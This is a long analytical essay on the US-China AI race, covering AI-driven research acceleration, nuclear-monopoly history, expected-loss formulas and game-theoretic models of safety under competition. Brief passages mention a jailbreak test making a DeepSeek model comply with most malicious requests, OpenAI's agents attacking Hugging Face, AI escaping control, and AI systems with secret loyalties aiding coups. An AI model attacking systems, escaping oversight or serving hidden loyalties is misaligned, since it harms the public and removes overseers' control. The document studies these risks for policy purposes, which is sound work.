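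Whether the jumps continue depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson finds the first link much stronger than expected. The second remains doubtful, because experiments need compute, and a shortage of it could hold research back however many AI researchers a company runs. So far, more labour has produced about a twofold speed-up without hitting that limit, which refutes only the most pessimistic views. Davidson considers continued acceleration more likely than before but far from certain, and expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration. On the arithmetic above, a six-month lead would then amount to a factor of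 10 to 32 instead of 3.

American companies' large advantage in compute supports the case for a widening lead. Once AI does most of the research, compute is needed to run the researchers as well as their experiments, so a country with ten times the compute could run far more of both.

### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gave to the correct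 next piece of text used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

The timing suggests that the burst of progress may instead have come from a backlog of earlier research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. A company that clears such a backlog will progress quickly for a time, regardless of who did the research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

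Despite the fall in loss, two indexes of general capability have so far stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own curve, notes that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

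In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if good ideas are getting harder to find and AI is doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models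 in mind.

All these companies still rely on people for the part of research that is hardest to score. In METR's latest tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that although Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, it is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI is probably speeding up research at one or more leading companies, but there is much less evidence that it will keep doing so, faster each time.

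### Followers, copying and theft

Even a large speed-up gives no lasting lead if others soon have it too. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so the American advantage would have to be decisive at once. Katzke and Futerman also argue that, because military advantage is relative, rivals could keep rough parity by developing their own systems if AI improved a state's forces gradually.

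American companies behave as though knowledge spreads easily, and Anthropic's redactions are one sign of this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceding that publishing the loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", though he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. A trained model is also a set of computer files. A spy who copied them would obtain in a day what the developer had spent months and billions of dollars making, although the spy's government would still need enough compute to run the model.

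Followers could find it harder to catch up if the strongest models were kept secret instead of sold. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a company that kept its best system for internal research would prevent outsiders from distilling it. The company would also give up the income from selling the system, which it may not be able to afford for long if its computing bills are enormous. A government project could afford to keep its system secret because it wouldn't depend on sales.

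### From better AI to national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known argument that inventing a technology first matters less than people suppose. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies earlier industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, in Ding's account because it had a much broader base of mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use across many industries. Japan's success in electronics in the 1980s did not let it overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

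Armed forces adapt slowly as well. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity's effects on warfare were broad but took decades, and favoured countries with a strong civilian electrical industry. An army that acquires a better AI model must still connect it to its equipment, test it, retrain its officers and decide how far to trust it. If AI follows this pattern, China's targets for adoption could matter more to the balance of power than a few months' difference between the best models. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the pattern does not necessarily favour Beijing.

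Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that human-level AI, unlike electricity, could do much of the work of its own adoption. It could write the software, redesign the factory and train the staff, which would remove much of the delay. This argument is strongest for hacking, where a better model can be useful on the day it is ready. It is weaker for missiles, ships and submarines, which have to be physically built. In all of Ding's cases, people did the work of adoption, so the cases are a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

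The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question whether winning the race would let a state dominate the losers completely. Mateusz describes lesser advantages the United States might gain, such as being able to win a war against China and its partners but only with heavy losses, or having more weight in negotiations without being able to dictate terms. He complains that most advocates of racing do not explain what America should do then.

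### Nuclear weapons and the will to use a lead

A country that would lose a war can still deter one if it can destroy a few of its enemy's cities. Katzke and Futerman therefore think any decisive advantage must include a way around nuclear deterrence. The country leading in AI would have to find and destroy the other side's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any surviving missiles, or disable the command system used to order a launch.

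The leader would have to stop a rival's nuclear warheads almost perfectly. If the rival can launch 200 warheads and the leader can stop each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, and on average two get through. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the leader would need a reliability of about 99.95 per cent. This calculation assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently. An attack on the command system might stop all of them together, which is one reason hacking features so often in accounts of how superintelligence could win. But the leader could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and its government would have to risk its cities on a system never used for this purpose. The rival might also attack the AI project before it was finished.

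The last step is political. Mateusz points out that a state able to impose its will might still find it morally unacceptable to do so, and gives the extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age tools. Any modern army could overwhelm them, yet they have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz admits that the comparison is limited, because nobody has much to gain from ruling the island.

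### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly is one close historical test of whether a lead in technology becomes lasting dominance. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the monopoly lasted 49 months, more than five times as long as a nine-month lead in AI. Throughout that period, the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

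America gained much less from its atomic monopoly than one might expect. Moscow rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take power across eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. Some Western thinkers, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten Moscow with war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman never issued such an ultimatum.

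Several of the obstacles described above were present. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test. Moscow also had a non-nuclear deterrent, because the Red Army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack.

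In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen distinguishes the US nuclear monopoly from the wartime race that came before it. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but coming second mattered less in the Cold War. On this view, the value of being first depends on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

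Atomic bombs could not help design better bombs, whereas a superintelligence might speed up weapons research, production and planning all at once. Four years of such progress could leave a rival much further behind than the Soviet Union ever was. But even without a nuclear rival, the United States needed time to build up its forces. Declassified figures put its stockpile at 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

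## Why a rival's victory might be hostile

The United States held a nuclear monopoly for four years and never used it to dictate terms to Moscow. Advocates of racing doubt that China's leaders would show the same restraint with superintelligence. They also think AI could change what a dictatorship can do to its own people. The fullest statements of this view are Anthropic's May 2026 paper, several essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. All of these writers have money at stake, which is a reason to check their premises but not to dismiss them. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and supplies the American government, and Aschenbrenner is an investor.

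### The argument

At its strongest, the case has five premises:

1. *Enforcers.* Every dictatorship has depended on police, soldiers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI could do their work and would not refuse.
2. *First access.* The state whose companies first build a more capable model can use its hacking and military abilities before others have a defence.
3. *Rules.* The political system that produces the leading AI shapes the rules under which everyone else uses it.
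4. *Permanence.* A ruler with obedient machines need not fear coups or revolts, so the regime might never end.
5. *Intent.* China's government would probably use a lead in these ways. An American government would not, or would do much less harm.

If all five hold, a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one. Even a modest chance of permanent tyranny is a very large expected loss, so the argument works without certainty about China's intent. Aschenbrenner can therefore write "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) and still conclude that the democracies must win.

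### Replacing the enforcers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. History gives this some support. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But refusal does not always help. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army removed him and soldiers still opened fire.

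The best-documented use of computers for mass repression is in Xinjiang, in western China. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a mobile app that officials there use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that combines data about people and flags some of them as potential threats. Officials detain some of those flagged and send them to political education camps and other facilities. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people, in a region where 13 million Turkic Muslims lived under heightened repression. A later Human Rights Watch investigation found that the platform flagged people for lawful activities such as travel, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called such predictive policing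 a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression.

In Xinjiang, the platform directed a large police force, but people still made the arrests and guarded the camps. Human Rights Watch examined the app between January 2018 and February 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so China built this system without anything like today's frontier models.

Newer models could do much of the surveillance. In Amodei's American example, the government could record every conversation in public places, far more than human staff could sort through, and have AI transcribe the recordings and work out each citizen's loyalties. This needs only software, but replacing riot police and prison guards would take robots, and Aschenbrenner's "millions of AI-controlled robotic law enforcement agents" are still a forecast.

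Even if the premise about enforcers is true, it does not show that finishing first matters. A China six months behind the United States could automate its censorship and surveillance six months later. Amodei warns that several powers could each have strong AI, with none able to defeat the others, and each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To prevent such repression in China, the democracies would have to keep capable AI out of the country or use their own lead to force changes there. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses.

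Repression can also spread through trade. Anthropic asserts that Chinese surveillance exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, but names no country. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides better evidence. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition systems from China, especially in years of unrest. AI imports from the United States showed no such pattern. The purchases from China coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, though this does not establish that the purchases caused the decline. China built up this trade while American companies led in general AI models.

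### First access to new weapons

Anthropic's main example of first access is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and link several of them into an attack without human help. With it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could have used the same list of flaws to break in. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

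This is the best-supported of the five premises, because a few months is long enough to exploit a flaw that nobody else has found. But the advantage is temporary, shrinking as defenders repair their software and rivals build similar models.

There is less evidence on conventional forces. Anthropic writes that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. It predicts that a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years", which conflicts with Ding and Dafoe's finding that militaries adopted electricity slowly. American forces also buy commercial models. The Decoder reports that Claude runs on classified American networks through partners such as the software company Palantir. Both countries are preparing to use AI in war, so the preparations do not show which of them would attack.

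Aschenbrenner's forecast goes much further. He compares the advantage from a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, so his comparison holds only if superintelligence compresses decades of weapons development into a few years.

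### Setting the rules, perhaps for ever

Anthropic's claim about rules rests partly on the weaker safeguards of Chinese models. It cites a CAISI test in which a common jailbreaking technique got one DeepSeek model to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety-test results. These figures describe how companies behave, not what rules Beijing would impose on the world. Chinese models also spread because the companies let anyone download them, which they can do just as easily whether or not China leads in AI.

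A country or bloc can set rules without leading in technology. The European Union had none of the leading AI companies when it passed its AI Act in 2024, but foreign firms must comply with the act to sell there. A commanding lead would probably give a country more influence, but a large market also gives it some.

The claim that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be permanent is entirely a forecast. Aschenbrenner points out that no past dictatorship has lasted forever, but argues that superintelligence could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator. Machines that obeyed one leader would not join a coup, and near-perfect lie detection would expose any plotters. However, dictatorships have also ended through defeat in war and quarrels over the succession. Foreign powers could still defeat the regime unless it dominated them all, and when the ruler died, control of the machines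 would have to pass to someone else.

Anthropic's paper does not fit well with the idea that a rival's victory would be permanent. It warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and describes an ongoing contest instead. In such a contest, a Chinese lead could do serious harm, but the democracies might later recover, in which case the loss would be much smaller than permanent tyranny.

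### Would Beijing use a lead this way?

Aschenbrenner cites the camps in Xinjiang, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass censorship, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule and the threats against Taiwan as evidence of the Chinese Communist Party's character. Apart from Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory, nearly all of this concerns people the party already rules. Repression at home is weak evidence of a plan to dominate other countries. Some brutal governments have left their neighbours alone, and Britain and France ruled colonial empires while they were becoming democracies.

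Two American critics accept part of the argument but reject its view of China. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports Amodei's call to stop selling chips to China, but thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

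The best reply is that leaders who behave cautiously while they are weak may behave differently once nobody can stop them, and that courts, elections and a free press constrain an American president far more than anything constrains Xi. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and therefore wants power to stay with systems that can correct their mistakes. Katzke and Futerman also prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy.

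### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials can make the first-access argument with the countries reversed. After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

American advocates have also written openly about what they would do with a lead. Amodei hoped that the military superiority he proposed in 2024 would lead to an "eternal 1991", as Katzke and Futerman point out. Washington remembers 1991 as the start of a period without rivals, but for the Chinese Communist Party it is the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommends that democratic intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also considers a stronger position, that people can no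 longer accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who takes these passages seriously has good reason to fear an American victory.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, a 2026 essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao criticises the description of AI competition as a race. Xiao argues that it hides how far research, talent and supply chains still cross borders, and leads officials to interpret even defensive measures as offensive. Xiao is especially worried about accidents. If one country's AI system malfunctions and disrupts something in the other, a mistrustful government may mistake the failure for an attack and have very little time to check. Xiao proposes modest steps such as joint exercises on system failures and a channel for reporting incidents. The essay does not discuss surveillance or Xinjiang, so it does not address the fear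 of automated repression.

The American and Chinese governments may fear each other equally even if they don't pose an equal danger to the world. Someone who believes a Chinese victory would be worse for humanity can still expect Beijing to treat an American victory as intolerable.

### Power inside the winning democracy

Advocates of an American victory assume that the United States would still be a democracy afterwards. Katzke and Futerman doubt it, because if superintelligence could overpower every foreign army, as the advocates believe, the few people controlling it could also overpower the American army, the police and the courts. A race would add to the danger, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, with little chance for the public to object. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers,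 2025), a shorter version of their argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it.

An American president who wanted to stay in office illegally would currently need thousands of officers to obey, but with a drone army might need only a few people. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people most likely to attempt such a takeover are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

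Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, shares much of this concern and proposes legal safeguards. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and the government could not use fully autonomous ones against Americans. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. Forethought adds that developers should audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would make a takeover harder, but several depend on power staying divided, and a crash programme would tend to concentrate it.

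Companies could also become too powerful. Amodei accepts that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such systems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed rules for everyone.

### What racing has to achieve

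All of this assumes that the winner controls its AI. An AI that escapes control is dangerous whichever country built it, so a government that races to prevent a Chinese victory must weigh that benefit against any added risk of catastrophe.

Let *p* be the chance that the United States finishes first, and *q* the chance of a catastrophe such as loss of control. Let *R* be the extra loss if China finishes first instead, and *C* the loss from catastrophe. The expected loss is then roughly (1 − *p*)*R* + *qC*. Suppose racing raises *p* by Δ*p* and *q* by Δ*q*. It removes an expected loss of Δ*p* × *R* and adds one of Δ*q* × *C*, so it pays only if

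Δ*p* × *R* > Δ*q* × *C*, or equivalently *C*/*R* < Δ*p*/Δ*q*.

If racing raises the chance of finishing first by 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe by 0.1, it is worthwhile only if catastrophe is less than three times as bad as a Chinese victory. For example, if a Chinese victory is a loss of 100, racing reduces the expected loss from it by 30. Racing is then worthwhile if catastrophe is a loss of 250, which adds an expected loss of 25, but not if it is a loss of 1,000, which adds 100.

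(The formula slightly overstates the benefit, because it counts the loss from a Chinese victory even when a catastrophe has made the winner irrelevant. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.2, correcting for this lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.9.)

People disagree about every input. For Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded government, the ratio *C*/*R* is 1, and racing is worthwhile whenever it adds more to the chance of victory than to the chance of catastrophe. At the other extreme, they quote the physicist Arthur Compton. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone who considers extinction ten times as bad as a Chinese victory could accept at most a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for a 30-point increase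 in the chance of victory.

The loss from a Chinese victory, *R*, depends on several of the questions disputed earlier. It is roughly the chance that finishing first brings lasting dominance, times the extra chance of tyranny under a Chinese winner rather than an American one, times the harm of that tyranny. The two columns below use invented numbers to show how far reasonable people could differ.

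| | Advocate of racing | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that finishing first brings dominance | 100% | 41% |
| Chance of tyranny if China wins | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of tyranny if the US wins | 10% | 20% |
| Harm of tyranny, as a share of *C* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resulting *C*/*R* | 1.25 | about 16 |

With a threshold of 3, the advocate should race and the sceptic should not. The danger of a takeover inside the United States affects the result through the third row, because a greater danger makes an American victory less valuable.

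Racing's effect on the chance of finishing first, Δ*p*, depends on how secure the American lead is. If the United States would have an 85 per cent chance of finishing first without racing, racing can add at most 15 percentage points. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less racing adds.

Δ*q* might even be negative. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety at the critical moment, whereas a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. If he is right, a lead lowers the risk of catastrophe. But racing doesn't necessarily produce a lead, since a rival that races just as hard keeps the gap small. Chip controls can widen the gap without any American company speeding up.

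Amodei now favours such a combination. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had concluded that companies must slow down, because of faster progress and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wants to keep the export controls while seeking coordination with China. He argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because careful developers can reduce it. In terms of the formula, he wants to protect *p* while lowering *q*.

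The formula leaves out the possibility that the risk of catastrophe depends on who is ahead. If Chinese laboratories would be more careless at the frontier than American ones, an American lead is worth more than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out war, the chance that a secret crash programme would make tyranny at home more likely, and China's response. China's government can make the same calculation about an American victory, and if both sides race, the gain in *p* may disappear while the added risk of catastrophe remains.

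## How rivalry reduces effort on safety

Whether racing is worthwhile depends partly on how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe. In most game-theoretic models, the added risk comes from a trade-off between safety and speed. Precautions take time, staff and compute that a developer could use to go faster, so a developer that fears losing takes fewer precautions. The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

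### The Armstrong model

In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, representing its talent and resources, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

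A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the second team stays behind if

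(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Lead needed for complete safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.25 |

When *e* is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.4, the second team would have to cut its own level to just under 0.2 to overtake. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the second team could win with a level of almost 0.3, which beats the 0.25 it would get by losing.

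The lead is measured as a fraction of the slowdown that complete precautions would cause, not in months, so a lead of 0.2 covers one fifth of that slowdown.

Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's. A leader that has no enmity toward its rival must still cut corners if the rival dreads losing. If the United States led, its precautions would therefore depend on how much Beijing feared an American victory. The advocate of racing in the earlier example thought a catastrophe 1.25 times as bad as a Chinese victory, which corresponds to an enmity of 1/1.25, or 0.8. If Beijing had the same enmity toward the United States, an American lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of only 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

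### Knowing how close the rival is

Teams may not know the size of the lead. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
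| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. For such a team, a small cut in precautions only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it adds danger if the team does win. Two teams that discover they are almost level know that the smallest cut could decide the race, so each takes fewer precautions than the other. Discovering a wide gap reduces the danger, because the leader is under less pressure to cut precautions and the second team gives up. When enmity is high and skill matters a good deal, the danger from close races outweighs this benefit. In the right-hand column it does not, and teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

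The result also assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck by making a state's chance of winning rise smoothly with its score, at a rate they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 5, and almost always if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* again. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the example they plot. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more, so two states that know they are level have less to gain from reducing safety.

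Historical cases suggest that information about a rival's progress can either calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the US government learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed American officials that a rival had just beaten them, which led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite project. Both cases are better evidence that rivalry causes haste than that it causes accidents.

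Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals can react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information only to judge whether cutting precautions is worthwhile. The United States and China will probably compete for years, with many chances to react, which favours openness. In a final sprint, though, secrecy could be safer, as in Armstrong's model.

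### Laggards and the number of competitors

In the Armstrong model the second team never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a longer contest in which states can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before understanding it well, and the shared danger can fall when it catches up.

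A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a state that waits is certain to lose, at a cost of *e* (its enmity), and that a disaster costs 1. If it deploys early, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses at the same cost, *e*. Deploying early is better if *e* is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a state deploys early if its enmity exceeds 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, its enmity must exceed 0.67. American controls that hold China back might therefore make it either give up on a particular technology or act recklessly, depending on how far behind it falls.

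Safety research can also lose some of its value in a race. Stafford and his co-authors find that making a dangerous technology safer can encourage states to deploy it sooner, which offsets the benefit and sometimes reverses it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a smaller effect among three competing companies. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the companies raise the share of their compute that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they had kept their pace. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

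Companies in Gan's model move fast because a company that speeds up keeps all the commercial benefit but bears only part of the danger it adds. When racing, the three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research and set the strength of competition to match, so the model cannot be used to test whether competition is that strong.

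Economists disagree about whether more competitors make things worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that they do, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. With enough firms, all of them race even though they expect human-level AI to do more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness, and that the danger comes from having at least two. A contest between the United States and China is dangerous in both models.

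### When rules help, and how people behave

Safety rules do not always benefit the competitors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless developers work *v* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race for a large prize, developers who are all careless earn, on average, *v*(1 − *p*) times what they would earn if all were careful. They are therefore better off all being careful only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*.

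But developers do not choose to be careful on their own until the risk is considerably higher. Suppose a developer's opponent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a careless one, and gets it sooner. Care is then the better choice only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*). If carelessness makes work 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range developers are careful anyway, and below it the delay from regulation outweighs the benefit of fewer setbacks.

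The lower limit of 33 per cent would be alarming as a guide to policy, because Han and his co-authors count only the developers' gains and losses. A government would also have to count possible harm to everyone else. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), finds less need for regulation when a few well-connected developers influence many others, but a contest between two governments has no such network.

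All these models assume that competitors respond sensibly to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

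The other player mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than 80 per cent higher after the opponent had just made one. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though that effect was significant in only some of the models. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. They also may not apply to ministers and chief executives, who have advisers and much more to lose.

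### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

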